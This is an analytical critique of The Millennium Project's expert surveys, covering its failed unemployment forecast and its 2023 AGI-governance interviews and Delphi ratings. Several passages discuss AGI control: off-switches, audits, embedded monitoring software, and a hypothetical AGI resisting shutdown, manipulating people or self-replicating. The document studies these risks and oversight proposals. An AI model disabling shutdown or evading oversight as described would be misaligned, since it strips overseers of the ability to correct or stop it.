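Events can confirm answers only to the first type of question. If a panel expects 11 per cent unemployment in 2020, anyone can look up the figure in 2021, but no later event can prove a panel right or wrong in thinking that governments should guarantee everyone an income. Questions about policy fall in between, because a claim that a measure would work is a forecast that applies only if a government adopts the measure. Even then, nobody sees what would have happened without it.

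This limits what the accuracy research can show about much of the Project's work, including its 2023 survey on AGI, which was mostly about rules and institutions. Forecasting tournaments, in which organisers compare participants' probabilities with what happened, have the same limit. For questions about what to do, readers can still examine who was on the panel, how good the arguments were and whether a different panel would reach the same view. But a high rating for a proposal is evidence that the panellists support it, which is weaker than evidence that it would work.

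### Work/Technology 2050

The Project's three-year study of work and technology to 2050 is a useful test because it contained both kinds of question and the date for one of its forecasts has arrived. Erwin, in *Additional Reading*, describes a 199-page final report that drew on nine Real-Time Delphis, four to build scenarios and five to identify actions. More than 450 people from over 50 countries took part.

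The unemployment forecasts come from the first survey, which the Project published in its 2015–16 *State of the Future*. The fullest account is *2050*, by Cornelia Daheim, who runs the German Node, and Ole Wintermann of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. *2050* reports that the Nodes identified 298 experts. Of these, 37 per cent came from Europe, 33 per cent from North America and 30 per cent from everywhere else, although Asia and Africa have more than three-quarters of the world's people. Men outnumbered women four to one. Universities employed 24 per cent of participants, more than any other type of employer.

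The Project asked what percentage of the world could be unemployed in 2020, 2030, 2040 and 2050 if social, political and economic systems stayed the same and technological acceleration and globalisation continued. Extrapolations' *Unemployment Rates to 2050* reproduces the full wording and reports that 279 people answered. Their average estimates were 11 per cent for 2020, 16 for 2030, 20 for 2040 and 24 for 2050. Unemployment was about 6 per cent when the question was asked.

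The panel almost unanimously expected unemployment to rise. People who rated themselves as more expert in AI and technology gave a higher average for 2020, 14 per cent. For 2050, the more experienced forecasters averaged 27 per cent and the less experienced 21. Daheim and Wintermann conclude that the more respondents knew about forecasting and technology, the more unemployment they expected, though this knowledge was self-reported.

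The first forecast was far too high. The United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2022* (2022) puts world unemployment at 5.4 per cent in 2019, 6.6 in 2020 and 6.2 in 2021. The panel's average for 2020 was 4.4 points too high, even though the rate had been pushed up by a pandemic that few of them could have had in mind. The self-rated AI and technology experts missed by 7.4 points. A forecast that the rate would stay at 6 per cent would have missed by 0.6.

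The gap has widened since. World unemployment was 4.9 per cent in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Decent work and economic growth*, while a straight line between the panel's averages for 2020 and 2030 gives 13.5 per cent for that year. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that compiles these figures, expects about 4.9 per cent again in 2026, according to Lennon (2026) in *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*. To match the forecast for 2030, the rate would have to more than triple in four years. The ILO considers its estimates from 2020 onward quite uncertain, but by far less than the difference between them and the panel's forecasts.

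The wording gives the Project some defence. The forecast was conditional on systems staying the same, though that condition had more or less held by 2020, since no large country had introduced a basic income or otherwise stopped relying on wages. The Project also asked what "could" happen, so some people may have given a bad case instead of their best guess. If so, the average mixes two kinds of answer and is hard to interpret.

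"Percent of the world" was also vague. Our World in Data's *Unemployment rate* (2026) explains that the ILO counts as unemployed only people in the labour force who have no job, are looking for one and could start soon. That excludes someone who has given up looking, or a former clerk who now sells phone cards on the street. Technology could therefore do a lot of damage without raising the official rate much. In 2025, 57.9 per cent of the world's workers were in informal employment, and one in five young people was not in work, education or training. Yet the informal share has barely changed since 2015, so informal work doesn't account for the missing unemployment. Asking about the share of adults in paid work would have avoided part of the confusion.

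Using averages may also have raised the figures. Some respondents expected unemployment of up to 50 per cent by 2050, or nearly total unemployment. If nine people say 10 per cent and one says 90, the mean is 18 and the median is 10. For this reason, Rowe and Wright suggest using the median, or a mean without the extreme answers.

The forecasts for 2040 and 2050 may still prove right, and the panel made some good points about causes. It ranked robotics first among the technologies likely to displace workers, at 7.5 out of 10, with AI at 6.8, but participants also wrote that automation would reach office and professional work. In more than 1,000 comments, some participants said that self-learning AI would transform employment only near 2050 or later, while others expected faster change. A planner in 2015 could have learned more from that disagreement than from the average forecast.

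The Project's publicity gave the number more weight. Its 2015 press release, *Global scenarios and national workshops to address future work technology dynamics*, presented as a key conclusion that the world faced "massive unemployment by 2050" unless work and economics changed. The Project later called long-term structural unemployment "a business-as-usual forecast" in an outline of the study. The remaining phases started from the number, which was an average of 279 conditional guesses.

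The answers on income were also reported in different ways. In May 2015, The Millennium Project announced that nearly half of participants thought a guaranteed income would be absolutely necessary or very important by 2050. Daheim and Wintermann put support for a basic income at 60 per cent, perhaps because they counted milder answers. Either figure could be described as broad support, but both are below a threshold of 75 per cent.

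In later surveys, The Millennium Project asked its panel to rate one set of 22 proposed remedies on how effective each could be by 2050 and how feasible it was to carry out in time. Those ratings depend on the panel's view of the problem, so if unemployment stays near 5 per cent, some of the remedies will have been meant for a crisis that did not happen.

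## The 2023 collection of 55 leading figures' views on AGI

The Millennium Project began its study of AGI governance by collecting opinions, then ran a Delphi survey. It published the opinions in *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), a 66-page report with statements by researchers, executives, officials and commentators under 22 open questions. The Project lists 55 people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Bill Gates and Elon Musk, but more than half of them did not answer the questions.

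### How the Project gathered the views

The Project's AGI steering committee reviewed articles, conference papers and online material, wrote the questions, and chose people from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia. The questions cover how AGI might emerge, values and alignment, governance, and control. The Future of Life Institute and the Dubai Future Foundation paid for this phase.

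In slides for its planning meeting that November, The Millennium Project (2023) reported that it had interviewed about 25 people and "documented" another 30. For those 30, it took statements from talks, articles and posts and placed each under the question it seemed to fit. The people it approached directly could choose which questions to answer, and some replied in writing.

Altman is one of the documented figures, and most of his statement on the path to AGI condenses the OpenAI post *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The post also suggested independent audits before the release of new systems, limits on the growth of computing power for the most advanced projects, and government insight into large training runs. These proposals bear on the Project's questions about governance and audits, but the Project left them out and has no statement from Altman under those questions.

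The 55 figures are not a survey sample, and readers cannot work out from the report what share of them supports a treaty. The best-known people appear mostly in the early pages. The Project quotes 31 people on the path to AGI but only seven on enforcement, and none of those seven is from OpenAI, Google or Meta. The list includes Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, but the report contains no statement from him. The Project also prints ChatGPT's answers to two questions, although ChatGPT is not on the list.

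A few people supply much of the material on governance and control. Ben Goertzel, who runs the decentralised AI network SingularityNET, answers 21 of the 22 questions. An anonymous OECD retiree, listed under "AGI Existential Risk", answers 19.

Some respondents had ties to the study. Jaan Tallinn and Max Tegmark belonged to the Future of Life Institute, which was funding it, and both argued in their statements for the six-month pause in AI development that the institute had called for. Paul Werbos, a retired US science official, and an editor from SingularityNET were on the Project's AGI team. These ties don't seem to have biased the report toward the Project's position, since SingularityNET's founder, Ben Goertzel, was one of the sharpest critics of government regulation.

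Finnish futures researchers who discussed the report that September noticed that the people selected were overwhelmingly male and mostly from the United States or China (Heinonen and Pättikangas, 2023, in a presentation also titled *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence*). They wondered whether people from the Global South or the Nordic welfare states would have answered differently, and wanted an analysis of the answers by background, which the Project did not provide.

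### Timelines and routes to AGI

The table shows six of the expectations the Project published in 2023. The Project often gives no date for the documented statements, so some may be older.

| Respondent | When AGI might arrive |
|---|---|
| OECD retiree | Possibly within one to five years |
| Ben Goertzel | Possibly within a few years |
| Demis Hassabis | Within a few years, maybe within a decade |
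| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montréal | Significant probability of superhuman AI within a few years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google | 20 years or less, with five years not ruled out |
| Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley | About 20 years, possibly much longer |

Until recently, Hinton had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years. He compared the future to fog, in which a person can see clearly for a hundred yards and then nothing, and put the wall of fog about five years away. Russell thought that important ideas were still missing and would take at least a decade to emerge, and perhaps another decade to work at the scale of AGI. Both men could be right if AGI arrives in 20 years, but they disagree about how likely it is to arrive much sooner.

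Russell's main example was planning. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can look 50 or 60 moves ahead. With the same ability, a robot that sends a command to its motors every millisecond could plan only about 50 milliseconds ahead. People can plan much further ahead because they plan at several levels at once. For example, someone decides to visit a friend, then chooses a train, without thinking about individual muscles. Russell said in 2023 that researchers did not know how to get AI to do this.

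Others disagreed about how to build AGI. Gabriel Mukobi, a doctoral student at Stanford, thought that existing language models needed little change to become AGI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wanted researchers to abandon generative models and build systems that learn how the world works by observing it. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington doubted that deep learning would be enough. He thought that even a perfect combination of the five main approaches to machine learning would fall short of human ability without some form of self-organisation.

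The OECD retiree explained that the difficulty of regulating AGI depends on how developers reach it. If AGI requires much larger models, governments need to control only a few AI companies, cloud providers and chip manufacturers. If better algorithms can turn a model like GPT-4 into AGI, many more people could build it, and governments would have to police all of them. A treaty designed to control only those few companies could then fail completely.

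The disputed line between narrow and general AI may also move over time. Lambert Hogenhout, a data official at the UN Secretariat, did not expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, because people would keep changing their definition of it as the technology improved. He thought the tools of 2023 would have counted as AGI by earlier standards.

The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2023) estimated that states would need about ten years to reach agreements, design a governance system and begin using it. Since some developers thought AGI was possible within that time, it concluded that work on governance should begin immediately. The argument is reasonable for Russell's timeline. But if AGI is only three years away, a ten-year process would be too slow even if it began at once, and governments would need faster interim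 measures.

### Whether alignment is possible

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said he had tried for ten years and given up, and that development should stop. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI start-up Conjecture, called full alignment extremely hard. He had a more modest aim of building a system whose limits its developers would know before they ran it.

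Goertzel thought that researchers had already solved the problem in theory. He argued that ChatGPT almost always answers correctly when asked what an ethical person would do. But a system can describe ethical behaviour without being disposed to behave that way. Yudkowsky made this point in a tweet that the Project quotes under another question, saying that a superintelligence would know what people want and that the hard part is making it care.

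Goertzel did not think this would be hard to do. He worried more that the companies and governments that own AI would use it to pursue their own dominance. In his view, a safe design would be of little use with such owners, whereas Yudkowsky's view implies that ownership hardly matters.

Russell argued that perfect alignment is neither feasible nor necessary, provided that the AI remains uncertain about what people prefer. For example, a household robot told to clear a desk with an old letter on it will throw the letter away if it is certain its owner wants an empty desk. If it is unsure how much the letter matters, it has a reason to ask first. It also has a reason to let its owner switch it off, since a person reaching for the switch is evidence that it has misunderstood something. Russell wanted developers to prove that such safety properties would last as a system changed. If that was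 too difficult, he would restrict AI to forms for which they could prove it, such as systems that only answer yes or no.

LeCun was less worried and compared the task to corporate law, which societies already use to align powerful organisations with the common good. Yudkowsky replied that corporations consist of human beings, who care at least somewhat about other people, and that superhuman AIs could act faster than regulators and coordinate far better than companies. Courts can also punish a company after it does harm, but punishment would not help if the first serious AI failure was irreversible.

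Domingos rejected the word "alignment" because he thought AI has no values, only an objective function, the quantity that a system is designed to maximise or minimise. He considered incompetence the greatest danger, since AI was already making bad decisions about people's lives, and concluded that smarter AI would be safer. His conclusion holds for errors caused by ignorance, but not for a system with the wrong objective, because greater ability would help it pursue that objective.

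The Project misquotes Altman as saying that it is "almost impossible" to keep AI aligned as it becomes superintelligent, which makes a risk he acknowledged look close to a prediction of failure. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, those words came from Fridman, the interviewer, who was summarising Yudkowsky's view and asked how far Altman disagreed. Altman answered that there was "some chance of that" and that people had to take the possibility seriously to put enough effort into solving it.

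Altman's emphasis has since changed somewhat. According to Fortune (2025), he still treated alignment as urgent and unresolved in an interview with the comedian Theo Von. But SecurityBrief Asia reports that he has described a shift away from "classical AI safety thinking", which assumed that developers could align and manage a few systems in isolation. He now argues that many advanced systems will require a broader social response, including better cyber defences and ways to detect biological threats. He had already told Fridman that he expected many AGIs, so the change is mainly in what he thinks safety requires.

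Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, hoped in the 2023 report that alignment would progress faster than capabilities. His successor, Jakub Pachocki, has since argued that the risks of accelerating AI development are growing and that neither the industry nor governments are ready, according to Fortune (2026).

### International rules and the harm they could do

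Irakli Beridze, who heads an AI centre at the UN's crime research institute, wanted countries to negotiate a treaty at the UN with AI companies taking part, as chemical companies had for the Chemical Weapons Convention. He said that, as far as he knew, nobody was yet discussing a UN convention or agency for AGI.

Several respondents suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that separate rules in 193 jurisdictions would be bad for companies as well as for the world. Hogenhout thought an agency could do some good but would be much harder to set up than the IAEA. Atomic bombs already existed when states founded the IAEA, while nobody knew what AI would be able to do in five or ten years. Nuclear programmes need rare materials and special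 equipment, but AI developers share their methods openly and can work almost unnoticed.

The OECD retiree considered every existing governance model inadequate for superintelligence because arms control and aviation safety can survive occasional failures, while a single unaligned superintelligence could cause human extinction. This argument sets an almost impossibly high standard, and it holds only if one failure would be final. Someone who expects warning signs and smaller accidents first could accept a system that improves over time.

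Respondents disagreed on whether rival powers would cooperate at all. One at the Russian Academy of Sciences thought serious global cooperation was impossible because the United States and China would do anything to stay ahead. Bengio was more hopeful, noting that the superpowers signed nuclear treaties during the Cold War because each side stood to lose more without them. A later article by Emerj, respondent Dan Faggella's research firm, quotes Bengio as expecting rules to start in the United States, then extend to China and finally become a strongly enforced treaty. The OECD retiree proposed a similar sequence. It offers one answer to the Project's timing problem, since domestic laws and bilateral agreements could come before a treaty.

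The Project also asked what harm governance could do. The Russian Academy respondent feared that a global system could quietly protect the current leader in AI and keep other countries behind. Goertzel expected large companies to capture the regulations and use them to shut out competitors. Domingos thought policymakers who did not understand AI were listening to the people it threatened instead of those who built it. He cited the EU's data protection law as a well-intentioned mistake.

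The OECD retiree worried that someone could take over a powerful global regime and use it for other purposes. The retiree wanted checks and balances and a mandate limited to existential risk, but thought that even a global surveillance dictatorship was arguably better than extinction. That comparison gives people who consider extinction unlikely little reason to accept such a regime. They would have to weigh a small chance of extinction against the chance that the regime becomes tyrannical, and the report has no estimate of either.

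Goertzel's alternative was to spread AGI across open networks that nobody owns, like the internet. He accepted that criminals would use these networks too but expected well-meaning users to outnumber them. The retiree feared that as the technology spread, a doomsday cult could build a superintelligence on purpose. A well-meaning majority would not help much in that case, because one such group would be enough. Goertzel's argument is more persuasive for ordinary crime, where many defenders can limit the damage from a few attackers.

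### What enforcement would require

The seven answers on enforcement range from audits to invasion. Yudong Yang of Alibaba's research institute proposed that a regulator set audit standards, certify algorithms, and use inspections, fines and sanctions against violators. Juan Del Ser of Tecnalia, a Spanish research centre, wanted worldwide audit certification and an identifiable owner accountable for each system. Beridze stressed verification that all countries could trust.

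A respondent at the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations would rely on international criminal law and Interpol, supported by governments. Interpol shares information among national police forces but cannot arrest anyone, so this approach would still depend on each government's willingness to act against its own companies.

Karl Schroeder, a science fiction writer, thought that nobody could control AI through software and suggested a mandatory chip with built-in goals that developers could not alter. Russell, answering a different question, wanted hardware that would not run code without a safety certificate. Chips are easier to count than copies of a program, but either plan would require cooperation from the countries that make chips, and existing computers without these controls would remain in use for years.

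The OECD retiree wanted "ultimate and absolute enforcement powers", including the right to invade a country and replace its leaders if it was about to endanger humanity. Goertzel agreed that real control of AGI would take extreme measures, which he compared to the dictatorship in George Orwell's *1984*, so he opposed trying to control it. Neither discussed how an international body could use force against a nuclear-armed state such as the United States or China, the countries most likely to build AGI.

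The retiree added that if researchers concluded that nobody could make superintelligence safe, governments might need a pause of 10 to 20 years and might eventually have to destroy most of the world's computers. The retiree acknowledged that this could bring down modern civilisation if there were too little time to prepare, and wanted people to start imagining how societies could do well without digital technology.

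### Questions that assumed a treaty

Several of the Project's questions took international rules for granted. It asked how to manage the cooperation "necessary" for a global governance system and how treaties could prevent the centralisation of power, but not whether countries should have a treaty on AGI. Critics could raise objections when answering its open questions about governance options and the risks of governing AGI. On other questions they had to reject the premise, as Shaoqun Chen, a Chinese technology executive, did by answering that treaties could not stop technological monopolies.

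Others could skip the question, so the seven people who answered on enforcement may have been more interested in a treaty than those who didn't. The report cannot show how many of the missing answers were due to opposition, lack of interest or the Project never asking.

The wording of one question also changed. In the appendix's list of interview questions, it is about what powers would make "an international AGI treaty" effective, but the heading above the answers has "a UN Convention on AGI" and the November slides have "the UN Agency". At least one answer mentions a UN convention, so some people may have seen a different version. The heading obscures the fact that a person can support a treaty among a few countries without wanting the UN to run it.

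The question on audits began by "assuming" that they would have to be continuous. Goertzel supported this premise by arguing that a system that keeps changing needs continuous checks. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, wanted audits to focus on how people use AI systems, because limits on research could slow work on alignment. None of the five people quoted considered whether periodic inspections would be enough, or how much continuous ones would cost.

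The Project also printed a list of seven possible governance models with the interview questions. It noted that one of them, a decentralised TransInstitution, "could be the most effective". TransInstitution is its term for a body run jointly by governments, companies, universities, NGOs and international organisations. Anyone who received the list before answering would have known which model the Project favoured.

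The Millennium Project's press release, *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (2023), went further than the answers. It described the sources as "55 AI experts", although they included a podcast host and a novelist. It listed possible military enforcement as a key finding, but that idea came mainly from the OECD retiree. Sutskever had said that "next token prediction", the training method behind language models, could surpass human intelligence. The release changed the phrase to "the next advance", which makes a claim about a method sound like a warning about the next model.

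Glenn used the same release to call for a UN convention and a UN agency on AGI. Heinonen and Pättikangas, by contrast, took from "many of the respondents" the message that governments should not regulate the development of AGI itself. At least ten of the 55, including Russell, Bengio, Musk and Marcus, wanted regulation, a pause or a stop, so the Finnish summary understates the support for limits. But few of the ten mentioned the UN, and the Project had not asked all 55 whether they wanted the convention it was now proposing.

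## The 2023 Delphi survey on rules and institutions for AGI

In the second phase of its AGI study, the Project asked a larger panel to rate 41 possible rules and five models of global governance, which it had drawn up from the first-phase material. The survey ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023 as a Real-Time Delphi, in which participants could read each other's comments and revise their answers. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports the results.

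Participants may not all have had the same kind of AI in mind. The report uses the Project's full definition of AGI, which includes the ability to edit its own code and act autonomously. The public invitation, *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (Di Berardo, 2023), defined AGI only as AI that can find new strategies for new problems at least as well as people. This shorter definition leaves out self-improvement and autonomous action, which some of the rules in the survey were about.

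### The panel

The Project recruited participants through its Nodes and other contacts. It wanted politicians, diplomats, international lawyers, ethicists and futurists as well as AGI experts. Di Berardo told people to answer only the questions they felt comfortable with and promised not to attach names to answers. The invitation included the access code, so anyone who saw the web page could join.

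The Project counted 338 sign-ins from 65 countries and 229 people who answered at least one question. It also reported that 113 people looked without answering, which would leave 225. This difference is minor, but the Project's later descriptions vary more. Its *Future AI* (2026) describes a survey of 335 people from 65 countries, and one of its web pages says that all 335 assessed the proposals, although about a third of those who signed in gave no answers. The executive summary of the 2024 *State of the Future* gives the panel size as 299.

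The publisher's page for Glenn's 2025 book on the study, by contrast, mentions 47 countries. This matches the participant list in the 2024 report, which has about 215 names. Participants could ask to be left off the list, so a few countries may be missing, but 47 is still a better guide to where the answers came from than 65, which includes the countries of people who looked without answering.

Europe accounted for 39 per cent of the panel, North America for 22, Latin America for 19, Asia for 17 and Africa for 3. These shares can't describe the 229 respondents exactly, because no whole number of people out of 229 gives the published 38.56 per cent for Europe. They may cover everyone who signed in and gave a location. Of those who stated their gender, 76 per cent were men.

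The list also shows how much recruitment depended on active Nodes and personal contacts. It has 12 names from Bulgaria and two from India. Five people on it work for LKS, a Basque consulting group. Three of the people behind the survey, Glenn, Gordon and Di Berardo, also took part in it.

Few of the participants seem to work on AI: perhaps 20 on a generous count, less than a tenth of the list. An exact count is impossible because about 30 entries give only a place. Only four participants list an organisation with AI in its name. Others are AI researchers at universities, including Stuart Russell, Gabriel Mukobi, Tong Zhang of the University of Illinois and Antonio Chella of the University of Palermo. One participant lists Microsoft as an employer, and nobody lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta.

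The publisher's page for the book nevertheless advertises the latest thinking of "300 AGI experts". Combining the perhaps 20 AI specialists on the survey list with all 55 first-phase contributors, including the novelist and the podcast host, gives only about 70 people, because at least five of the AI specialists and commentators appear in both groups. The 2024 *State of the Future* more accurately calls the panel "futurists and related experts".

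A broad panel makes sense for a subject that involves law and diplomacy as well as engineering. But the Project did not break down the ratings by profession, so readers cannot tell, for example, whether the AI researchers thought software inside an AGI could reliably audit it, or whether the lawyers thought states would allow foreign inspectors to read the code.

### Ratings of the 41 rules

Participants rated each rule on a scale that went up to 10. The Millennium Project lists the rules under six questions and gives the percentage of people who rated each one 9 or 10. The table combines the six lists and shortens the wording.

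| Proposed rule | Rated 9 or 10 (%) |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable a human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention | 75 |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI, never as a person | 74 |
| No operation or changes by unauthorised people or machines | 73 |
| People and automatic systems can turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules | 70 |
| No subliminal or psychological manipulation of humans | 68 |
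| No changes to historical data or records | 66 |
| UN agency can address and deter dangerous AGI arms races | 66 |
| An AGI cannot switch its own power, or another AGI's, on or off | 66 |
| Proof that an AGI shuts down automatically if it violates rules | 65 |
| AGI experts and ethicists help manage the UN agency | 60 |
| Output must carry a statement that an AGI generated it | 60 |
| Respect for Asimov's three laws of robotics | 60 |
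| Strict security, secure infrastructure and vetting of staff | 59 |
| Monitoring for early signs of ASI | 59 |
| Compliance with a potential UN convention on AGI | 57 |
| Developers prove safety before the UN certifies a national licence | 57 |
| Governance can anticipate and adapt to changes in AGI | 56 |
| Built-in audit software pauses an AGI after unexpected or undesired actions | 55 |
| Demonstration of how deepfakes and disinformation are prevented | 52 |
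| Criteria for when an AGI may act alone and when it must ask a human | 52 |
| AGI reinforces human development and does not treat people as commodities | 51 |
| Proof of alignment with agreed international principles and standards | 50 |
| Clear distinction between governing AGI and governing ANI | 49 |
| Audit of training material for bias and shared human values | 49 |
| Ability to govern both centralised and decentralised AGI | 47 |
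| Unscheduled inspections by authorised third parties | 47 |
| An AGI can distinguish how people act from how they should act | 45 |
| Continuous audits as part of national licensing | 44 |
| An AGI can explain the reasons, assumptions and limits behind a requested action | 41 |
| Human supervision of self-improvement and self-replication | 41 |
| Clear national liability laws and a defined role for the UN agency | 40 |
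| UN agency has random access to AGI code | 40 |
| National AGI licensing procedures ("trust label") | 39 |
| Protocols for AGIs from different countries and companies to interact | 39 |
| Independent monitoring system like the UN's climate panel, the IPCC | 38 |
| Power to intercept chips and electricity of serious repeat offenders | 38 |
| Users keep a log of AGI use, like a flight recorder | 33 |
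| UN governance software inside every AGI | 33 |
| Embedded software links every AGI to governance systems for continuous audits | 29 |
| An AGI has a self-reflective and compassionate capability | 29 |
| Lessons from verifying nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties | 28 |

Participants gave the highest ratings to rules that ensure people can stop an AGI or recognise it as a machine. They were less enthusiastic about the intrusive powers a UN agency might need to reach its goals. While 66 per cent gave a top score to the agency being able to deter an arms race, only 40 per cent did so for its access to code, 38 per cent for intercepting chips and electricity, and 33 per cent for putting its software inside every AGI.

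The low score for national licensing is more surprising. Only 39 per cent gave it a 9 or 10, although under the Project's plan governments would license AGI systems and the UN agency would certify their licensing procedures. The words "trust label" may have made licensing sound voluntary. Support may also be wider than that, because 57 per cent gave a top score to proof of safety before a licence is certified.

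A low figure in the table does not necessarily mean that the panel opposed a rule. A rule that everyone rated 8 would score zero, while one that 40 per cent rated 10 and everyone else rated 1 would score 40. The Millennium Project doesn't publish average ratings or full distributions for the 41 rules, so readers can't tell a rule that most panellists mildly liked from one that divided them.

The Project also doesn't say how many people rated each rule. It counted 2,109 numeric and written answers in the whole survey. Votes on the five governance models account for 920 of these, which leaves 1,189 for everything else. If each rating counted as one answer, the average rule had at most 29 ratings. If each list of rules counted as one answer, each list could have had nearly 200 participants. The second seems more likely, since about 180 to 190 people rated each governance model, but the difference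 is large enough that the Project should have published the numbers.

Some participants explained their scores, and they used the scale in different ways. One gave UN software a 7 because they found the idea attractive but unrealistic. A participant, possibly the same one, gave the monitoring of early signs of ASI a 10, mostly because a high score would make people more likely to discuss it. The first score mixes desirability with feasibility, and the second is partly an attempt to influence the result.

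Similar rules also had quite different scores. The four rules about shutdown or power switches scored from 65 to 75 per cent, and those about auditing from 29 to 55 per cent. The most popular auditing rule has the AGI pause itself after unexpected behaviour, while the least popular connects every AGI to governance systems that watch it continuously. Participants may have wanted the safety feature without constant official surveillance. The surrounding questions may also have affected the scores, since one participant gave higher marks to the whole list that included the self-pausing software because those rules were clear and applied only to the AGI.

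Sixty per cent of the panel gave Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics a top score, slightly more than did so for strict security or proof of safety. This suggests that some participants rated an idea highly because it was familiar. In Asimov's stories, a robot may not injure a human or allow one to come to harm, must obey humans unless this would break the first law, and must protect itself unless this would break either of the others. As one participant pointed out, Asimov built his plots around the ways these laws fail or conflict. A regulator could not enforce them without first defining "harm" precisely enough to test for it.

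The Project set no threshold for consensus in the report. Only the off-switch rule received a 9 or 10 from at least 75 per cent of respondents, the median threshold for consensus in the review by Diamond and colleagues. The comparison is strict, however, because respondents can agree with a rule without giving it a 9 or 10.

### Votes on the five governance models

The Project asked how effective each of five models would be, from "very high" to "very low". The first was a UN AGI agency that would leave some tasks to the International Telecommunication Union, the World Trade Organization and the UN Development Programme. The second would put the most powerful AI chips into a few internationally supervised computing centres, with equal access for every country in the treaty. The Millennium Project (2023) credited this idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky in its planning slides.

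The third was a TransInstitution, the jointly run body the Project had favoured in the first phase, which would use narrow AI systems for particular tasks. The fourth was a UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI. In the fifth, AGI would emerge from the work of many developers, such as those in Ben Goertzel's SingularityNET, and nobody would own it.

The Millennium Project published the raw votes for these questions. The mean scores below count "very high" as 5 and "very low" as 1.

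| Model | Very high | High | 50/50 | Low | Very low | Total | High or very high | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransInstitution with narrow AI | 30 | 60 | 54 | 27 | 8 | 179 | 50% | 3.43 |
| UN AGI agency with other bodies | 25 | 60 | 54 | 33 | 12 | 184 | 46% | 3.29 |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 30 | 54 | 57 | 26 | 20 | 187 | 45% | 3.26 |
| Supervised computing centres | 25 | 50 | 41 | 41 | 23 | 180 | 42% | 3.07 |
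| UN agency with two divisions | 25 | 53 | 63 | 26 | 23 | 190 | 41% | 3.16 |

The published shares for the top two models, 51 and 47 per cent, are one point higher than the response counts give, because the Project added percentages it had already rounded. Ninety of 179 people rated the TransInstitution highly, a majority of one. The UN-led model had 85 high ratings and the decentralised model 84. The supervised computing centres rank fourth by share of high ratings but last by mean rating, because 64 people thought they would be ineffective, more than for any other model.

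These ratings do not show which model each person would choose, because participants could rate several highly. Some of the models could also operate together. For example, a UN agency could supervise computing centres. The decentralised model is as much a way of developing AGI as a way of governing it. Two participants commented that it would probably happen anyway, so some high ratings may have been predictions rather than endorsements.

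### A margin of error and its limits

For a random sample, the usual 95 per cent margin of error for a share p among n people is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For the UN-led model, p is 0.462 and n is 184, which gives a margin of about 7 points, or a range of 39 to 53 per cent. The range for the TransInstitution is 43 to 58 per cent. If different people had rated each model, the margin for the gap between two models would be about 10 points. The gap between these two is 4 points, and the largest gap between any two models is only 9.

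The mean scores allow a slightly finer comparison. By the same reasoning, the TransInstitution is ahead of the two lowest-scoring models by more than chance would easily explain, but it is not clearly ahead of the UN-led or decentralised model. Many of the same people rated all five models, so an exact test would need their individual answers, which the Project has not published.

Strictly speaking, though, none of these margins is valid. The formula requires every member of a defined population to have a known chance of being chosen. Here, Node Chairs and other contacts picked people they knew of, others could join through the web page, and nobody had a list of the world's relevant experts to sample from. OPRE (2024), a US government research office, describes the chance of taking part in such a sample as unknown and unknowable. The formula also requires independent answers, but participants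 in a Real-Time Delphi can influence each other.

*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) allows surveys without random samples to report measures of precision only if researchers explain their statistical model and how they checked its assumptions. Otherwise, researchers must state that they give no such measures. Langer (2026), a pollster, reminded AAPOR's conference that the association had called a margin of error for an opt-in sample "misleading". The Project did not publish a margin of error, so the calculation above shows only how uncertain the ranking would be under better conditions.

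A small change in who took part could have altered the ranking. If 21 more SingularityNET supporters had taken part and rated only the decentralised model highly, that model would have had 105 high ratings out of 208 and moved from third place to first. A larger panel recruited the same way would have had a smaller calculated margin of error but could have been just as unrepresentative.

Missing answers add more uncertainty. Of the 229 people who answered at least one question, 50 didn't rate the TransInstitution. Its support among all 229 would have been 39 per cent if those 50 had all rated it low, and 61 per cent if they had all rated it high. The Project also doesn't report how many participants returned to revise their answers, so it is unclear how much the Delphi format changed anyone's mind.

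### Questions that assumed a UN agency

Four of the six questions about rules asked what a UN AGI agency should include or require when it certifies national licences. None asked whether the agency should exist. Someone who opposed it could give its features low ratings, skip the question or object in a comment, but someone who supported the agency and disliked a feature could respond in the same ways.

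The 57 per cent of the panel who gave a top score to "compliance with a potential UN Convention on AGIs" did not necessarily all want the convention. The Project asked about compliance as a feature of an agency's design, and a participant could think that any such agency should enforce the convention without wanting the agency or the convention.

The Millennium Project had called for both the convention and the agency three months before the survey opened. Asking experts to improve a proposal is a normal use of a Delphi survey, but their suggestions are weak evidence that the proposal is the right one. AAPOR (2022) advises researchers to avoid wording that presents only one side of an issue and to remember that people tend to agree with what they are asked.

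The questions about governance models were more open, because participants could say that a UN agency would be ineffective, rate a decentralised alternative and describe a model of their own. But the Project did not ask them to rate an agreement among a few leading countries, a system that relied only on national laws, or a halt to AGI development. In its November slides, the Project also listed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with enforcement powers, which it described as easy to understand but probably "too static" for AGI. It left that model out of the ratings too, although several people in the first phase had suggested it.

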